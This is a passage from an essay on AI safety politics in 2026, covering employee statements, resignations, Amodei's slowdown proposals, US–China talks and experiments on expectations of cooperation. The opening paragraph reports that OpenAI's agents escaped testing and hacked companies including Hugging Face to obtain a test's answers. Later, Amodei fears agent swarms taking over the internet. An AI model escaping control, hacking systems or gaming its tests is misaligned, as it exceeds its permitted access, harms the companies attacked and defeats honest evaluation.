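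Many signers also seem to have become worried recently. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July, a week before the statement. The companies the agents hacked included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Nolan, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills, and Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited this incident when signing. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said that things were moving much faster than he had expected a year earlier. These people describe a change of mind, so they were not hiding this worry earlier.

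There is some evidence on the other side, because two close observers of the industry had underestimated how much support such a statement could attract. Mowshowitz took the statement as evidence that support was "stronger than we thought". Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, had published probabilities for several ways the world might handle advanced AI. After the statement, he raised his probability of a careful approach. He called the numbers guesses and said he was responding largely to that day's news, but also to other evidence from the previous two months. Mowshowitz notes that such a revision reflects both the statement's expected effect and the discovery that it was possible at all. If even close observers misjudged the signers, legislators probably did too. But Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo may have been surprised by the companies' willingness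 to endorse the statement rather than by the employees' private opinions.

Amodei offers a more direct hint of falsification. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that his company's earlier, more modest policy requests had felt like all that was possible. If he wanted stricter rules at the time, his public requests understated his private preference because of what he thought politicians would accept. On slowing down, however, he describes a change of mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares using them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

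The statement is therefore a poor example of people breaking a silence. It did show readers outside the companies that the worry went well beyond a few famous people, and that employees of rival companies would sign the same text. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such texts useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, and credible public signals "give them cover" to do more.

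### From a signature to a resignation

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was among the named signers in July. On 8 September, he announced his resignation in a post much less cautious than the statement. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

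His signature in July didn't show how strongly he would speak out six weeks later. He may have been holding back, or the details of the Hugging Face incident that emerged in August may have alarmed him further. Either way, leaving Anthropic made his words more credible. He gave up his shares shortly before a stock market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion, so it is hard to accuse him of advertising its products.

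Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, took a different risk by agreeing with Coxon while still working there. Axios reported that he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and safety committee the same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better ways of controlling it, "most people could die". Both men are senior and have unusual job security, but their employers evidently tolerated remarks that David Krueger says researchers once feared would end their careers.

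Critics complained that Coxon had told the public nothing it could use. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini agrees that Coxon should have been more specific, but suggests that his vagueness might make it easier for others to follow, since they would not feel obliged to prove their case. A short statement has much the same advantage, but also the same drawback, because a regulator can do little with a general fear.

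Politicians nevertheless responded quickly. On 10 September, the news site Semafor reported that Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on an AI safety bill. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) relays the sources' claim that Coxon's resignation was the main motive. Cruz's involvement is notable because he had earlier treated AI regulation as a burden on business.

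Coxon probably affected the timing, but the sources were anonymous and there were other reasons to act then. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, was preparing an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices that week urging them to pass safety legislation, and an election was two months away. Coxon's resignation reached 150 million people just after AI agents had hacked a company, and the hacking may explain much of its effect.

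### Company leaders propose a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei went beyond the July request and called for AI companies to slow down now. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

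He proposed to begin with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

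Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Any agreement that stops rivals from exploiting each other's restraint has this attraction. But because the leader gives up little by supporting such an agreement, the call is weak evidence of how much Amodei would sacrifice for safety. The commitment to admit evaluators is stronger evidence, because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else.

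Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had already asked in July why the companies needed help at all: "They could just stop." The researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the usual answer, that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Irving thinks the situation has become so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow. He accepts that this depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz did not agree in August, but he was "a lot less confident" than two weeks before.

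On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on his proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

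David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Critics had made the same charge against the 2023 statement. The charge is stronger against a detailed bill than against a sentence about priorities, because only a bill can include the licences or fixed costs that keep small rivals out. Amodei's rules would apply to the companies with the most powerful models, including Anthropic. Whether the rules protected those companies from competition would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how much compliance cost a newcomer.

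### Dismissals and private doubts

OpenAI then made speaking out look riskier by dismissing Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as Tech Times UK reported on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI publicly accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

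The three researchers disagree. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly.

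All three had signed the July statement by name, and Wang had added that "we need to have a real slowdown option". OpenAI is unlikely to have fired them for this, since it endorsed the statement and about 270 of their colleagues also signed by name. Nobody outside the company can tell which account of the dismissals is right. Whatever the motive, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking out, because colleagues who can't tell exactly which rule the three broke may become more cautious about all the rules.

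About one in six of OpenAI's signers chose to be anonymous in July. If OpenAI's share were much higher on a similar statement in 2027, and the share at other companies had not risen, it would suggest that the dismissals had frightened people.

The dispute is also relevant to the complaints about Coxon. Hubinger could say in September that AI might kill everyone and still keep a job at an AI company. But the specific evidence that critics wanted from Coxon is often confidential, and OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information. So employees can be free to state a probability of extinction but afraid to explain what they saw at work that led them to it.

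In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI privately doubted whether their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. General worry about extinction was already known at both companies, but these employees did not put their names to doubts about particular products, which could hurt sales and reveal what their employers were building. The report is better evidence of hidden views than the July statement, because the doubts conflicted with the companies' commercial interests. But it relies on private conversations, so it cannot show how many employees had these doubts or whether their colleagues underestimated that number.

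### What became law or practice

During 2026, company leaders and senators began to propose measures that few of them had publicly supported before, though few of these became binding. On 29 September, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump at the White House, and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering turning it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

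LaCasse reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two AI safety bills by the week of Coxon's resignation. Coxon did not bring about these laws, since the legislature had to draft and pass them before Newsom could sign them. Stanton (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that legislation in Congress had "largely stalled".

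| Measure | Prominent supporters in 2026 | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside AI companies | Amodei | Anthropic had started voluntarily |
| Audits and board oversight | Six companies and the White House | Voluntary accord. California law also requires a register of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Independent assessment of new models | California's legislature and governor | California law, with approved assessors due by 2028 |
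| Federal safety requirements | OpenAI, Amodei, senators from both parties | Largely stalled |
| International tools for slowing AI | The July signers, OpenAI, Anthropic | A hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders | Proposed |

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a safety law. Stanton expects the White House to resist them. If they pass a law, the voters who told them in November that they were unhappy about AI may deserve as much credit as the researchers who signed statements. Many of those voters were worried about jobs, electricity bills and data centres before they had heard of extinction risk.

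OpenAI also changed its behavior, pausing training after the Hugging Face incident. In August it decided that a new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of OpenAI's safety policy, and it restricted access to the model. Altman still intended to release Astra soon. The company was reacting to what its systems had done, under a policy it had adopted earlier, and would probably have taken the same steps if nobody had signed anything.

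The US government had already delayed powerful AI models before more than a thousand employees asked for the means to do so in the July statement. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar capabilities. These restrictions were temporary, and the government applied them with few published rules.

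## The argument that public pessimism makes treaties less likely

The US government can delay an American company's model, but it can limit Chinese models only if China agrees. Many people who would like AI development to slow down doubt that such an agreement is possible, and say so in interviews, essays and policy papers. Campaigners for a treaty reply that saying this makes an agreement less likely, because governments rarely attempt something that everyone calls hopeless.

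### From a remark to a missing treaty

According to this argument, when respected people say in public that an AI treaty is impossible, officials, researchers and journalists learn that this is the accepted view, and that the others have learned it too. Those who would like a treaty stop proposing one, because they expect to look naive or waste their time. Everybody then notices that nobody is proposing a treaty, and takes this as confirmation that the pessimists were right.

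| Step | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Respected people call a treaty impossible | They say so plainly and in public | They say only that it is hard, or impossible for now |
| Others learn that this is the accepted view | Listeners hear the same message and know that others heard it | They understand it differently, or hear other experts disagree |
| Supporters stop proposing a treaty | They fear looking naive, or think a proposal needs allies | They propose it anyway, or suggest another kind of cooperation |
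| Their silence confirms the view | People take silence for unwillingness | People know that supporters feel discouraged, so silence tells them little |

The last step depends on how well people understand why others are silent. Suppose an American official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that China would accept limits on AI. She reckons that a willing China would have a 40% chance of proposing talks in any given year, and that an unwilling China would never do so. After a year without a proposal, she should lower her estimate that China is willing to about 38%. But if she realises that talk of hopelessness has discouraged China too, so that even a willing China would have only a 10% chance of proposing talks, she should lower her estimate only to 47%.

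The harm comes from officials who don't make this correction. They are like students in a lecture nobody understands, who each assume from the others' silence that the others understand it. A single powerful government can also break the chain at the third step by proposing a treaty anyway.

### The critics

In 2023, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author, Gabe, published an attack on people who privately wanted a halt but asked for less. When Leahy and Gabe discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, they kept hearing that stopping progress towards AI with general human abilities would be great but was infeasible. These people said they would therefore ask for something feasible, and would avoid mentioning a halt because it would make others take them less seriously. Leahy and Gabe answered that anyone who feels trapped by what is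 politically acceptable should realise that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

Leahy and Gabe's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Many safety researchers endorsed these policies publicly but said much less about their belief that a saner world would stop building more capable AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then used his company's policy to present a moratorium as an extreme position. When Leahy and Gabe argued for a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

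These researchers played down their wish for a halt because they believed it was hopeless, though they did not announce that belief. In Kuran's terms, pessimism about what was feasible gave them a reason to falsify their preferences, which made a halt look more extreme than it was. Leahy and Gabe wanted leading organisations to declare their real view in a press release, and staff and company heads to follow. They admitted that people who spoke honestly would suffer for it at first.

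Leahy and Gabe also called hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people "lying", and readers objected. One gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The objection to the word is right, because this compromise is dishonest only if the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20. But the effect that worried Leahy and Gabe doesn't depend on anyone lying. If a thousand people honestly campaign for $15 and never mention $20, a legislator may conclude that nobody wants $20.

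Another reader asked whether most people at the organisations concerned held the hidden belief, and feared that campaigners would start to treat honest disagreement as dishonesty. This is a serious gap in the case, because Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations, gave no count of them, and acknowledged that some people did want to keep racing. A third reader defended them by pointing to Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. A senator asked Altman about his earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he answered by talking about jobs. Altman may have been understating the danger, but his answer doesn't show that he wanted a halt.

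Another critic, on an online forum, disputes the belief that regulation and treaties have become impossible everywhere. In this writer's experience, people who believe this are seldom lawyers and tend to treat the United States as the only country that matters. The European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws governing AI, and rival powers agreed on rules for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The writer is particularly disappointed by researchers who pushed for regulation two years earlier and now talk about ethical guidelines and industry standards. The writer thus sees the third step of the argument as already happening, although some of those researchers may simply have changed their minds.

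The national laws are good evidence that competition with China does not rule out regulation, especially since China has passed strict laws of its own. They are weaker evidence about treaties than the nuclear agreements are, because a government can enforce a law at home without trusting a rival.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI authors, challenges the assumption that coordination is infeasible. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) observes that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all say that AI seriously endangers humanity but keep building it. She asks what would stop the four from pausing if they agreed that they wanted to. On reaching the leader of China, she asks, "None of the CEOs have his phone number?" She also points out that the four are rich and clever, and that one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances.

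Grace asks questions without proposing a plan, and some of the questions have answers. Readers replied that chief executives get some of their power from investors who expect progress, and might lose it if they stopped. A company that trusts its own methods of controlling AI may also prefer an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half share. Still, the post shows how often people call coordination impossible without naming the obstacle. Five months later, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. This fell short of a pause, but it was more than many people would have predicted in April.

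### The pessimists

In the May 2025 New York Times interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Ross Douthat asked Vice President J. D. Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, explaining that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

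Amodei gave a similar reason at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis had said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer more time. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him he could just slow down. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said this would leave him and Hassabis to settle the pace between themselves, which he was confident they could do.

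Neither man said a treaty was impossible. Vance's answer also shows how the second step can fail, because readers in one online discussion interpreted it in opposite ways. One thought warnings about AI had failed completely if the vice president still thought a pause might hand victory to China. Another was encouraged that he had not immediately dismissed the idea, since officials in Washington had spent a decade assuming America must win every technological race.

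Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, set out a more systematic case in 2026. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and that it currently prefers to shield the industry from regulation. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The United Nations needs consensus, so it tends to settle for very little. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026 at $527 billion, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI law. Countries also disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard to show that anyone has broken a rule. Chatham House calls cooperation "near impossible" under present conditions and thinks a lasting system may emerge only in response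 to a crisis.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, formed its view partly from its own unsuccessful effort to promote a neutral international body that would identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that the obstacle was rival states' refusal to commit themselves, rather than uncertainty about what to do. In June 2026, it applied this lesson to Anthropic's promise to research ways of verifying a pause, arguing that even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, the others would have no way to make it stop. The group also doubts that self-improving AI would become autonomous and all-powerful, so it sees less to lose than Grace does if governments never agree.

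The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026) goes further. It takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, but argues that no rational state would pause however great the danger. The threat of later punishment may not deter states from cheating in a race to superintelligence, since the first to pass some level of ability could win permanently. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody passes that level, the chance that the race is still open falls to 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty.

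The essay claims that this rules out cooperation, which is too strong. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual restraint can last if the chance of a further round is at least 1/3. A game with a 90% chance of a further round each time is certain to end eventually, but the players can still restrain themselves until then. The essay's better point is that a cheat can choose when the race ends and take the prize. Other states may not notice in time, because dangerous research can look like ordinary or even safety research until it succeeds.

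The author then applies minimax regret, a rule under which a state chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose that the present situation is worth 10 to a state, winning the race 100, losing it 0, and getting caught cheating −20. A state that pauses may lose a race it could have won, a regret of 100. A state that cheats may get caught when it could have kept the 10 it had, a regret of 30. Under this rule, the state should cheat because its worst-case regret is lower.

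A reader pointed out a weakness in this argument, which is that a state that cheats may lose too. If it is possible that nobody can control a superintelligence, and that building one would leave every state with −1,000, then a state that built one while its rival kept the agreement could have a regret of 1,010. The worst regret from pausing would still be 100, so under the rule the state should pause. The reader also suggested a crude way to enforce a pause, which was to ban giant data centres and the most advanced chip factories. The author replied that inspectors would still be unable to tell whether a rival's computers were doing safety research or cheating, and doubted that limits on computing power would be enough if better software could achieve more with less of it.

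The essay still ends by tentatively suggesting that the United States and China might be safer if they developed AI together, so that neither could win alone. The third step of the argument can therefore also fail if someone who loses hope in a pause proposes another form of cooperation.

### Describing incentives or adding to them

Pessimists reply that they describe incentives and do not create them. This is true of obstacles that would remain even if every government expected the others to cooperate. China would still want to protect its model weights from foreign inspectors, and the United States would still want its companies to lead. Chatham House reports on both of these obstacles, and more optimistic essays would not remove them.

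Other obstacles on its list depend partly on what countries expect of each other. Chatham House reports that medium-sized powers have become less willing to accept strict rules because they worry about their access to advanced technology. Such a country might support strict rules if it expected twenty others to do the same, but keep quiet if it expected to be alone. A respected institute that calls cooperation near impossible could therefore make this obstacle slightly larger, even if its description is accurate.

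Pessimists also argue that false hope does harm. Diplomats who spend years on an unreachable treaty could have worked on something smaller, and a treaty that everyone can sign may do nothing. Participants in an online debate about a mutual pause described a worse outcome, in which two governments that both intended to cheat might negotiate inspections they knew would not work. They would then move their AI research into secret programmes, leaving safety researchers outside to study old models. Others thought that even this would slow AI down, because companies would lose the prospect of enormous profits and developers could no longer improve their systems by testing them on the public. One participant thought talks were worthwhile even with a low chance of success, because so much was at stake.

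Two people who both give a treaty a 5% chance can still disagree about whether to try for one, because they expect different amounts of harm from a failed or fake treaty. This disagreement tends to stay hidden in public discussion when people call a treaty "impossible" and don't explain further.

Some pessimists not only doubt that a pause will happen but also oppose discussing one. In the same debate, one participant argued that Chinese agents would try to influence any American discussion of a pause, so the best strategy was to block such discussions. Someone who follows this advice is trying to create a silence that others will later take as evidence that a pause has little support.

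### How pessimism differs from the 2023 statement

The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted to bring out a worry that people found difficult to voice. Pessimists about treaties mostly speak openly. Vance and Amodei gave their views on the record, and Chatham House published its own, so there may be little hidden pessimism left to reveal.

If anyone is hiding their views, it is more likely to be the people who want a treaty or think one is possible. One participant in an online forum on AI risk reported that suggesting governance as a solution there felt risky, because an influential minority would call the idea delusional. Nobody appears to have surveyed officials or researchers to find out how many privately think a treaty is more likely than they admit.

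A person who calls a treaty impossible also hasn't said whether they would want one. Someone who wants a treaty with reliable inspections can use the same words as someone who would refuse any treaty, so a listener cannot tell an assurance game from deadlock. The speaker could remove much of the ambiguity by adding that they would accept limits if China did. Amodei came close at Davos when he said he wished he had five to ten years. Vance hinted at it too when he said he doubted a pause because China might not join. Officials in Beijing could reasonably find Vance's reason mildly encouraging.

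Pessimism also affects decisions more directly than a warning about extinction does. A government that hears the warning still has to work out what to do. In an assurance game, a developer's decision to hold back depends on whether it expects its rival to do the same, and it may need to be two-thirds sure. A prediction that rivals will cheat bears directly on that expectation, so it can make a treaty less likely even if everyone who makes it is sincere and nobody is hiding anything.

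None of this justifies asking pessimists to keep quiet. Hiding doubts about enforcement would itself be knowledge falsification, and it would probably backfire, because governments that discovered it would stop trusting hopeful experts. Negotiators also need to know where an agreement is likely to fail. Critics can fairly ask pessimists to separate what they want from what they expect, and to say what would change their minds.

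### The American and Chinese talks as a test

Relations between the United States and China offer a rough test of this argument. At a summit in California in 2023, President Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up a channel for AI emergencies. A large American delegation travelled to Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but its Chinese counterparts dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic, according to four people who were there, cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In early September, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years had passed without another official dialogue.

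By then the two presidents had agreed to try again. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Doubt remained widespread. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nothing had been signed in May. Shortly before the September talks, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said, "my expectation is very low", as quoted in The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

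The dialogue went ahead that month. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

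The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These talks count against the idea that pessimism permanently keeps governments from negotiating. If it did, neither side would have proposed a dialogue after the failure in 2024 and two years of doubt. Advances in AI seem to have prompted them. The day before Trump and Xi met in May, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) argued that talks could now succeed where earlier ones had failed. New American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, Chinese models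 would probably soon do the same, and Bessent had warned of attacks on banks. This fits the pessimists' view that governments respond to incentives, and Chatham House's expectation that they will act when the danger becomes hard to ignore.

The test is also much easier than the one the pessimists have in mind, because a channel for reporting incidents does not limit what either country builds and requires little trust between rivals. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance adds that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Those who predicted no binding treaty have been right so far.

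There is slight evidence of a gap between Washington's public and private positions. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described discussions taking place while Trump publicly rejected such guardrails. He may have been more willing to cooperate than he sounded, or he may oppose worldwide regulation but still want a way to handle accidents. Either way, a third country that heard only his public remarks could have underestimated what Washington would discuss.

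It is harder to judge whether pessimism caused delay. The talks that began in September 2026 might have begun a year earlier if fewer people had thought them pointless. But the gap between the 2024 and 2026 talks had other causes, including the Chinese delegation's lack of interest in 2024 and a change of government in Washington. The Americans were hopeful in 2024 and came away with nothing, whereas in 2026 the governments agreed on something even though analysts had expected very little. Two rounds of talks are too few to show that expectations don't matter, but they suggest that China's own concern about AI mattered more.

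Better evidence of delay would be an official record from 2024 or 2025 showing that somebody considered proposing limits on AI but dropped the idea because everyone expected China, or the United States, to refuse. Even a short delay could matter if Chatham House is right that agreement will come only in a crisis. Governments would then have weeks to agree on inspections that normally take years to design, and would depend on whatever drafts had been prepared while a treaty still looked hopeless.

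## Experiments and surveys on expecting others not to cooperate

An experiment might show whether an AI treaty would be more likely if fewer people called it hopeless, which two rounds of talks between Washington and Beijing cannot show. Researchers could tell some participants that China, or a rival company, would probably keep an AI agreement, tell others that it would probably cheat, and compare support for the agreement between the two groups. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from games played for money, a simulated AI race, and research on climate change and foreign policy.

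### People who give if others give

Suppose four people have 20 points each and can put any number of them into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with 40 points. But each point returns only half a point to the person who gave it, so a player who cares only about their own points should give nothing, whatever the others do.

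In an experiment published in 2001, the economists Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked participants how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. About half gave more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others gave.

Expectations can therefore confirm themselves. Suppose all four players give what they expect the others to give. If each expects 15 points, each gives 15 and ends up with 35. If each expects 5, each gives 5 and ends up with 25. Both groups predicted correctly, so the second group never learns that its members would have given more if they had expected more from each other. Judged by points alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but players who want to match each other treat it much like an assurance game. Players who give nothing regardless of what others do won't give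 more when they learn that others will.

People also seem to reason this way about other countries. In experiments in the United States and China, Chilton, Milner and Tingley found in *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment* that people's views on foreign takeovers depended partly on how the other country treated such investments. *Trade as a foreign policy issue* reports that reciprocity mattered in all three countries studied, especially towards allies, but that a significant share of people were uncooperative towards China and Russia whatever those countries did. If US officials feel the same way about AI, Chinese assurances will not make them more willing to cooperate.

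However, *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy*, a survey experiment in China, found strong public support for cutting emissions without waiting for other countries to do the same. But cutting emissions also cleans the air at home, whereas a country that slows AI development on its own may experience only the drawbacks.

### A laboratory race between two companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies in a simulated AI race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each company chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved it forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and immediately earned it more points, whatever the rival did. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied split the prize. But each unsafe choice raised the chance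 that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For a company that was unsafe in every round, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Exploring the data afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For players who had just played safely and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

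Someone worried about talk of inevitable cheating would expect this pattern, but it is weak evidence. The researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect because both players were also responding to everything that had happened earlier. Players also reacted to what a rival had done, rather than to a prediction of what it would do.

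Even complete trust would not have made safe play the most profitable choice. The race lasted nine rounds on average. Against a rival who always played safe, a player could win all 100 points by playing one unsafe round, at a risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous version. In that respect the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

### A climate agreement between the United States and China

In November 2014, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty, announced voluntary climate goals. The United States aimed to cut its carbon pollution by 26% by 2025, and China aimed to stabilise its own by 2030 and get a fifth of its energy from clean sources. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley (2017) used six surveys from 2014 to 2016 to study what people thought others believed about climate change. Three surveys covered Americans (1,815,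 2,073 and 1,131 people), and the other three covered 1,659 people in China, 1,054 scholars of international relations, and just over 100 congressional staff, respectively.

People in both countries underestimated how many of their compatriots accepted that the climate was changing and supported action. Those who rejected a statement gave lower estimates of how many others agreed with it. Congressional staff also underestimated public support for regulating carbon dioxide, and their own opinions influenced their estimates.

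In March 2015, the public and the scholars also said whether they expected each country to meet its goals:

| Who answered | Expected the US to comply | Expected China to comply |
|---|---|---|
| American public | 64% | 47% |
| International relations scholars | 48% | 37% |

Americans who expected their own country to comply guessed that 59% of Americans expected the same, while those who did not expect it to comply guessed that 40% did. The true figure was 64%, so both groups underestimated other Americans' confidence in their country's compliance. The scholars' lower confidence is not an error in the same sense, because nobody in 2015 could know what either country would do. Scholars may have known more about why governments break promises.

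Mildenberger and Tingley then told a randomly selected part of the American sample one finding from their Chinese survey, that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. This raised average support for the agreement by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller among conservatives.

The explanation for the change is less certain. Participants also estimated how many Chinese citizens expected China to meet its goals, and Mildenberger and Tingley attribute nearly 40% of the effect to changes in these estimates. Their figures, 0.09 points out of 0.35, give about a quarter. The researchers did not assign the estimates at random, so either share is reliable only if nothing else affected both the estimates and support for the agreement.

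The experiment is the closest available test of the idea that expecting more from China makes Americans more willing to cooperate with it. But participants read about what Chinese people believe, and it is the Chinese government that decides whether China complies. The Chinese survey also offered no "don't know" option, which probably raised the 98% figure. From an equivalent message about AI, Americans would learn how many Chinese people fear losing control of it, but not whether Beijing would admit inspectors.

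### Willingness to pay in 125 countries

The underestimation extends well beyond two countries. Andre and colleagues (2024) used a survey that asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69% said they would, but people thought that only 43% of others would. Powdthavee and Geiger calculated that the gap was about 44 percentage points in Guinea, 28 in Germany and 13 in France.

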